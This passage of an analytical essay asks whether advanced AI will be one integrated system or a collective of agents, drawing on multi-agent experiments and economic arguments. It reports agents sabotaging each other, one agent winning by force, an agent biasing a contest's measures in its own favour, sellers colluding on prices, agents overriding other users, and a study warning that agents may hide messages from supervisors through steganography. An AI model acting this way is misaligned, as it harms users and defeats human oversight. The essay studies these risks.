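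With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict never ended. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never ended. In most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, the agents reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

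That figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions before the truce. A typical truce began when the agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then apologized, removed the harmful code and asked a person to decide.

Better information could therefore end the suspicion, but the instructions to use three different languages would still conflict. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves with a contest over which version of the program performed best. The agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. When it won, the other two accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. This resembles office politics, even though the three agents had the same weights. A single agent with all three instructions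 would have had the contradiction in its context from the start and could have asked about it before doing any damage.

Agents that work for different owners face such conflicts all the time. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machine businesses in 20 simulated years. A classifier labeled 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned. Misalignment was more closely associated with shortages and the other side's behavior than with a model's ability alone. The study covered 13 models, so it can't show how much identical weights would have reduced misalignment.

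### When copies are too alike

Copies can also cause trouble by making the same choice. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch, or separate line of changes to the code, the same name. In another test, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all requested access as often as they could, and in one run the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. A plan that would have worked for one agent failed when they all used it, even though none of them was trying to jam the system.

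*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents drew on a resource. Of the agents running Claude, 92 percent followed the same cooperative pattern, as did 95 percent of those running Nova and all of those running Llama. People in the same position tend to vary more, and a group of people usually includes some who take advantage of the others.

In that experiment, 141 of the agents could stay solvent only by taking a lot, which would have harmed nobody. None of them took the maximum, and between 22 and 32 percent went bankrupt. Agents evidently don't always pursue the interests that a game's rules give them. In the game that Yadav and colleagues designed, by contrast, some agents seemed to pursue their own revenue despite instructions to help the group. The agents in the resource experiment all had similar prompts, however, and more varied prompts might have led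 to more varied behavior.

Similarity can even weaken a conflict that the designers intended. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each one to maximize its own profit. Suppose three sellers each buy the product for $10 and sell it for $15, with 100 customers in total. They share a profit of $500, or about $167 each. A seller that cuts its price to $14 can take all the customers and earn $400, but the others will then cut their prices too, and competition pushes the price toward $10.

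When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the cent. Human sellers also collude, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a mixture of models, so the experiment can't show that shared weights were the cause. Similarity also doesn't always favor cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

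### Does a second copy provide a second opinion?

Companies rely on differences between people to catch mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, provides a way to calculate how much of this benefit remains when agents are alike. It divides the part of an agent's trading that doesn't correct wrong prices into three components. One is common to all agents from the same model family, another comes from circumstances that all the agents share, and the third is the agent's own. If their variances are a, c and u, the correlation between two agents from the same family is

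ρ = (a + c)/(a + c + u).

When n agents' errors have correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. Suppose a is 0.2, c is 0.3 and u is 0.5, so ρ is 0.5. A hundred copies are then worth about two independent agents. If every agent came from a different family, ρ would fall to 0.3, and the hundred would be worth about three.

These variances are only an illustration, but they show why mixing models may help less than expected. In the simulated market, the most important circumstance the agents shared was their starting holdings, which made them run out of cash or stock at about the same time. Varying those holdings would have helped more than varying the models. Identical prompts and starting times may also explain some of the matching branch names.

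Different models also share some errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Discussion can make agents even more alike. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that agents that wrote code together converged in ways that hid and amplified their shared errors. In hiring decisions, a biased agent's influence lasted long after the researchers removed the agent. Mixing models didn't solve the problem.

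### Between a company and a single agent

A group of copies therefore has some of the problems of a company and some of the problems of a single agent:

| | Company | Copies of one model | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conflicting aims come from | Personal interests, targets and different information | Instructions, separate scores and different contexts | Contradictory instructions, or several values within the model |
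| What can reduce the conflict | Pay, contracts and new managers | New instructions, or one agent with responsibility for the whole | Clearer instructions or further training |
| What happens to a flaw in one member's character | It may affect only that person's work | Every copy probably has it | It affects all the work |
| Value of an internal check | Often high, because people differ | Lower, because copies tend to make the same mistakes | Lowest, because the agent checks its own work in the same context |

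Conflicts between copies should often be easier to fix than conflicts between people, because an engineer can rewrite every agent's instructions in a minute, while a company can't simply change what its employees want. But the engineer first has to notice the conflict, and in the sepsis and news tasks nothing in any single agent's instructions looked wrong. A flaw that comes from training is harder to deal with, since a reviewer that runs the same model may well have it too.

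## Will advanced AI be one integrated system or a collective?

An orchestrator and its workers are a single system in some ways and several systems in others. They have the same weights and the same owner, but each has its own context. Whether advanced AI will be one system or many therefore depends on what the parts share, and the answer can differ for each of six things:

| What the parts may share | Single model | Orchestrator with copies of itself | Market of different companies' agents |
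|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Only if the companies rent the same model |
| Context | Yes, until the window is full | Only what the briefs and reports contain | Only what the agents tell each other |
| Internal states | Yes, from layer to layer | Possible, but deployed systems appear to use text | Difficult, because the models differ and their owners may not allow it |
| Training | Yes | Sometimes in part, as when Moonshot trained Kimi's orchestrator but not its workers | No |
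| Objective | Usually, though values within the model may conflict | Usually, though separate instructions can divide the agents | No, because each agent serves its own company or customer |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | No |

People who predict one system or many are often talking about different things, such as who owns the agents or how closely the agents are integrated. One company could own a million agents that exchange only short notes, and a market could consist of four highly integrated systems that trade with each other. Better ways to share KV caches would change how closely agents are integrated without settling who will own them.

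### The case for integration

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines a company in which AIs do all the work, including management. He argues that training an expert AI may be expensive, but the company pays for it once and can then run thousands of copies. It could also copy a whole team whose members work well together. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers and follow a single strategy.

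A central AI would then learn from everything the copies had seen. Patel suggests three ways to merge their knowledge: written summaries, shared internal states, and direct changes to the central AI's weights. He expects models to exchange internal states much as the layers of one network do, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". A lesson one copy learned could spread through the company without the years of training people need.

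Orchestrators already receive written summaries, but the other two methods are less certain. If each of 30,000 managers sent the central AI a KV cache covering 40,000 tokens, the caches would cover 1.2 billion tokens, 6,000 times as many as fit in a 200,000-token context window. At 0.15 megabytes per token, about the size in Chen and colleagues' experiments with small models, they would take up 180 terabytes. Changing the weights would avoid this problem because the lessons wouldn't take up context. But each change would have to add what one copy had learned without damaging what the model already knew.

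Patel also expects the copies to have no interests apart from the company's. Copies have no careers to protect, but in the sepsis and news tasks they still did worse than a single agent when none of them was responsible for the whole task.

Patel is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. In a footnote, he says a narrow channel could be worth keeping because having to send separate tokens forces the sender to compress information into insight. The tokens wouldn't need to form a human language. A worker that has 20 words to explain why ridership fell, for example, must first decide which findings explain the fall. But the benefit depends on how well the sender can judge what matters, and neither worker in the bus example recognized that the ticket machines were important.

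### The case for a collective

The engineer Eric Drexler made an influential case for a collective in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). As Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Drexler expects superintelligent abilities to come from many AI services that each do a limited task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. Even AI research could speed up this way, with one service proposing a design, another training it and a third testing it, although none could do the whole job.

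Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. They think AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In their example, an orchestrator and three other agents prepare a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One of the three searches for news and company filings, one extracts figures from the filings, and one runs code to find trends.

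The economic argument for a collective is that the strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This gives developers a reason to build many specialized models, along with software that routes each task to a suitable one. Shared protocols, such as Agent2Agent for communication between agents, make it easier to combine specialists from different developers.

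The financial example is weaker than the economic argument because its three agents differ mainly in their tools, and an engineer could give all the tools to one agent. A patchwork keeps its advantage over a single agent only if something such as price, training or ownership prevents one agent from having all the skills.

The economist Robin Hanson had defended a related view against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate on their blogs, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought one AI could improve so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected an economy of AI systems that traded knowledge and improved together.

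Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs would have difficulty trading knowledge because they would store it differently. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. An engineer would usually find it easier to let a new system learn from examples than to import another system's knowledge.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then converge on standards. He also thought that an AI would need both a good design and an enormous amount of content, and that groups who shared their improvements would accumulate this content faster than anyone working alone. He had earlier given the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team didn't come close to dominating the industry, because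 useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community.

Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby learns from prepared data or from raw data fed into the right architecture. Hanson answered that babies also inherit information about which patterns to look for, and their parents direct their attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some built-in assumptions, but expected it to need fewer than a baby and to work out more for itself.

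Language models support part of each argument. They learn from a vast store of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest, but their internal states are often incompatible, as Yudkowsky expected. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, an adapter that worked between copies of a model failed when the sender was a version of that model with further training in programming. Such models can still communicate through text, because two models with different internal concepts of an apple can both read a sentence about one. Text is a common standard for different AIs, although a much narrower one than shared internal states would be.

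In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers both outcomes possible. He defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds whose combined performance greatly exceeds that of any existing thinking system across many general fields. He imagines a planet with today's communication technology and a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's caliber, the planet would have about 700,000 such people at once. Bostrom expects a collective to do best on problems that divide into parts its members can solve and check separately. He also thinks that gradually tighter integration could eventually turn a collective into one unified mind.

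### Limits on a single system

Context limits are one reason to use several agents, but they matter less as context windows get longer and summaries improve. Even in a large window, however, every file and abandoned idea stays in context and slows the agent's responses, as Anthropic explains in *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026).

Dividing the work can either reduce or increase the cost of reading. Suppose a task has five parts, and an agent needs the same background material for each part. The table compares one agent with five workers:

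| Background | Material for each part | Tokens read by one agent | Tokens read by five workers | Pairs of tokens to relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens | 210,000 | 250,000 | 3.5 times as many for one agent |
| 200,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 225,000 | 1,025,000 | 4.2 times as many for five workers |

Surveying five cities is like the first row, and making five small changes to one large program is like the second. Copies of the same model can avoid much of the repeated reading by reusing a KV cache of the background, but this reuse is harder between different models.

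Working in parallel saves time, but only on the part of a task that divides. If agents can share a fraction p of the work equally and k agents do so, the time falls to

(1 − p) + p/k

of what one agent would need, not counting the time they spend coordinating. When p is 0.9, ten agents need 19 percent of the original time, and no number of agents can reduce it below 10 percent. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's report that using tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent for complex queries. A single system might also learn to follow several lines of work at once, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out future designs that do this inside one model. The need for speed therefore favors parallel work, but not necessarily agents that can exchange only text.

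Distance limits how tightly an AI system can be integrated. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, and its owner moves half of its layers to a data center that far away. Each token then needs a 100-millisecond round trip as well as 10 milliseconds of computing, so the model slows to about nine tokens a second. The same delay would hardly affect an agent that sends a report once an hour. One highly integrated system could fill a building, where signals arrive in microseconds, but a worldwide system would probably consist of separate copies that exchange less information.

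### Specialists and owners

Cheap specialists are already useful. Willison (2026) had a main agent delegate substantial programming work to the cheaper model Claude Sonnet and trivial edits to Claude Haiku. The main agent kept the design and other work that needed judgment, and reviewed the code. Willison found that this used up the allowance for the more expensive model, Claude Fable, more slowly.

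The saving depends on how easily someone can recognize a bad result. Suppose the strongest model costs $1 per task and a specialist costs 10 cents, but the specialist fails at 20 of 100 tasks. Trying the specialist first and redoing the 20 failures with the strongest model costs $30 instead of $100. If checking each result costs another 50 cents, the total rises to $80.

Specialization doesn't always require separate agents. Many language models are mixtures of experts, in which each token activates only some parts of the network. These parts can specialize even though they share internal states and are trained together. Patel also expects separate specialists, but thinks they would share most of their factual knowledge because facts take little storage. He points out that a model with seven billion parameters already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than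 any non-expert has.

Private information is a stronger reason to keep agents separate, because people often want to limit what their agents share. Suppose a bus company's agent negotiates the price of new ticket machines with a supplier's agent. The bus company would pay up to $2 million but hopes to pay less. If its agent shared the KV cache of its instructions, the supplier's agent might learn the limit. A text message lets the agent reveal only what the bus company wants to reveal. The two companies could show each other their agents' code to build trust, but each would still have to verify that the other was running that code.

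Coordination is harder when agents have different owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments, using everyday tasks in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

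The remedies depended on the task. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. Blocking food orders until agents had read their messages also helped. A single agent acting for everyone would have avoided much of this trouble, but the users would have had to trust it with all their information. Friends ordering dinner may accept that, but competing companies probably wouldn't.

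### Keeping messages readable

Text also lets people check the messages agents send each other. If the workers in the bus example sent caches, an engineer who wanted to know why the orchestrator identified fares as the cause couldn't simply read them. Developers might therefore keep using text even if caches became faster and more accurate.

But a message in plain English may have a hidden meaning. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) warns that optimizing communication between agents can lead to steganography, in which agents hide messages in ordinary text. For example, two agents that train together might learn to use "ridership is broadly stable" as a signal to stop checking fares, and a person reading the message would notice nothing unusual. Joint training could therefore improve coordination but make the agents harder to supervise.

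Chatterji and colleagues note that copying a model's weights reduces a company's need to write knowledge down, but that written explanations could become more valuable if people have to understand and act on what the model has learned.

People can get readable communication without using several agents, because a single agent that reasons in text also leaves a record. A group produces a message at each handoff, which gives people a convenient place to intervene, but a large market of agents may produce far more messages than anyone can follow. Tomašev and colleagues caution that central oversight may be impossible in such a market, and that it is hard to tell which of many agents is responsible for a result. They suggest watching for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information, because such a group might have become the core of a more capable system.

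### How large would AI firms be?

By Coase's reasoning, a firm grows until organizing one more activity inside it costs as much as buying it on the market. AI could lower both costs, so cheaper communication inside firms doesn't necessarily make them larger. Suppose managing a firm's nth activity costs $10 times n, while buying any activity from outside costs an extra $1,000 in searching and negotiating. The firm then takes on 100 activities. AI could change this in several ways:

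| Change | Managing the nth activity inside | Extra cost of buying it | Activities in the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $10 × n | $1,000 | 100 |
| AI halves the inside cost | $5 × n | $1,000 | 200 |
| AI halves both costs | $5 × n | $500 | 100 |
| AI halves the inside cost and cuts the market cost by 90 percent | $5 × n | $100 | 20 |

Patel expects firms to become much larger, because an outside supplier would struggle to match the efficiency of agents that send their internal states to exact copies of themselves. Privacy strengthens this argument, since a company can let its own agents exchange whole caches but would risk exposing secrets by doing the same with a supplier, even one that used the same model. If caches become much more useful than text, companies will have a new reason to keep work in-house.

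Chatterji and colleagues identify changes that could instead lead companies to outsource more work. Companies sometimes keep work in-house because they fear that a supplier will exploit them or learn their secrets. If AI agents handled most transactions, exploitation might become less of a risk. If AI could work out a competitor's secrets anyway, keeping work in-house would offer less protection. Agents could also find suppliers and negotiate contracts more cheaply than people do.

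Firms could also have fewer employees but carry out more activities. Chatterji and colleagues mention speculation that one person with AI agents might soon run a company worth a billion dollars. Such a company would have a single employee but might carry out as many activities as a large firm does today. It would probably face strong competition, because other founders could use equally capable agents.

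Patel doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the whole economy. He draws on the writer Gwern Branwen to argue that a firm's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. For example, every copy of a bus company's AI manager might wrongly believe for years that passengers want more express routes. A competitor with a different plan would reveal the mistake by winning the company's passengers. The shareholders might not discover it by themselves, since Patel expects them to know almost nothing about the company while the AI managers know everything.

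Chatterji and colleagues assume that intelligence becomes almost free but that no AI can plan the entire economy. An AI that could do so might make separate firms unnecessary, because it could gather the knowledge now spread among millions of people and use it without markets. But allocating scarce resources among people with different wishes is a very large computation, and even highly capable systems might benefit from dividing it among organizations.

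### What engineers were doing in late 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic advised many of its business customers to use fewer agents. Its *Building agents* (2026) describes comparisons in which a single agent with skills frequently did better than either one agent with a huge prompt or an orchestrator with specialist workers (subagents). The agent with skills also often cost less and responded faster. Skills are instructions and knowledge that the agent loads only when it needs them, so they don't otherwise fill its context.

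Anthropic found that companies often gave each department its own subagent, so the system copied their organization chart. This is an example of Conway's law, the observation that organizations tend to design systems that resemble their own structure. One customer service system had about a dozen specialist subagents. The company found it hard to make them sound consistent, and each handoff added to the customer's wait.

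KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade article about Anthropic's guidance, lists further problems. Handoffs lost details, departments added conflicting rules to the same prompt, and each team measured its own part while nobody measured the final result. One customer reported roughly doubling its speed after switching to a single agent.

Anthropic advises customers to measure before they rebuild anything, starting with about ten sample tasks that have known good results. They should then first merge specialists that wait for each other's results, use the same data, or often work together. In Simon's terms, these specialists were never nearly decomposable. Merging them has risks. In one example, a support agent became faster but started answering a delivery-date question itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist. KIberblick notes that the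 guidance promotes Anthropic's own migration tools and doesn't name the customers. But it cites a separate comparison by the testing company Vals AI, which found in early October that teams of agents cost much more and hardly improved the results.

Stronger models may explain part of the change. Engineers once used separate classifiers, planners and specialists to guide models that couldn't manage a whole task. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) observes that a scaffold contains assumptions about what a model can't do alone, which become outdated as models improve. By October, Anthropic thought that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would do most of what many complicated designs did.

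At the same time, the largest groups were growing. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI started 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and got a solution back 88 hours later, according to Virani. If all the agents ran for the whole time, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. People still disagree about how much the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others guided OpenAI to its starting point. Anthropic also continues to use several agents for research, and it offers programmers teams of agents and a way for separate sessions to message each other.

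These two trends are compatible. In terms of the six rows, engineers are putting more information into one context for tightly connected work, and using many contexts for work that can be divided. The weights and the owner often stay the same in both cases. A customer service agent handles one conversation, in which the order, the delivery and the refund are closely related. A group working on a mathematical problem can try thousands of approaches at once and abandon most of them. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a crowded context measurably lowers performance, when several tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent has conflicting instructions or trouble choosing among its tools.

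### What each side should expect to see

The supporters of integration and of collectives should expect different developments over the next few years:

| What to watch | If AI becomes more integrated | If AI becomes more of a collective |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Deployed systems exchange internal states and give better answers than with full text | Text remains the usual channel, even between copies |
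| Training | Developers train orchestrators and workers together | Agents from different developers cooperate through shared protocols |
| Specialists | General models replace them, even for routine work | Routers send more of the work to cheap specialists |
| Difficult tasks | One agent with all the tools does as well as a group with the same budget | Mixed groups solve tasks that no single agent can solve with the same tools and budget |
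| Companies | They bring more activities in-house | They buy more work from other companies' agents |

The rows could also point in different directions. For example, companies might exchange caches internally while trading with more outside agents through text.

Tomašev and colleagues propose recognizing a patchwork AGI partly by a network's ability to solve tasks, across many fields, that none of its agents can solve alone. Without the condition about equal tools and budgets, this test is too easy to pass. In their financial example, the agent that searches for filings can't analyze them, partly because it can't run code. Giving it that tool might make the group unnecessary.

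A larger number of copies wouldn't favor either prediction, because Patel expects a company to run millions of them and supporters of a collective also expect very large numbers of agents. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the copies began to share internal states, and whether they still did better than one agent with the same information and computing budget.
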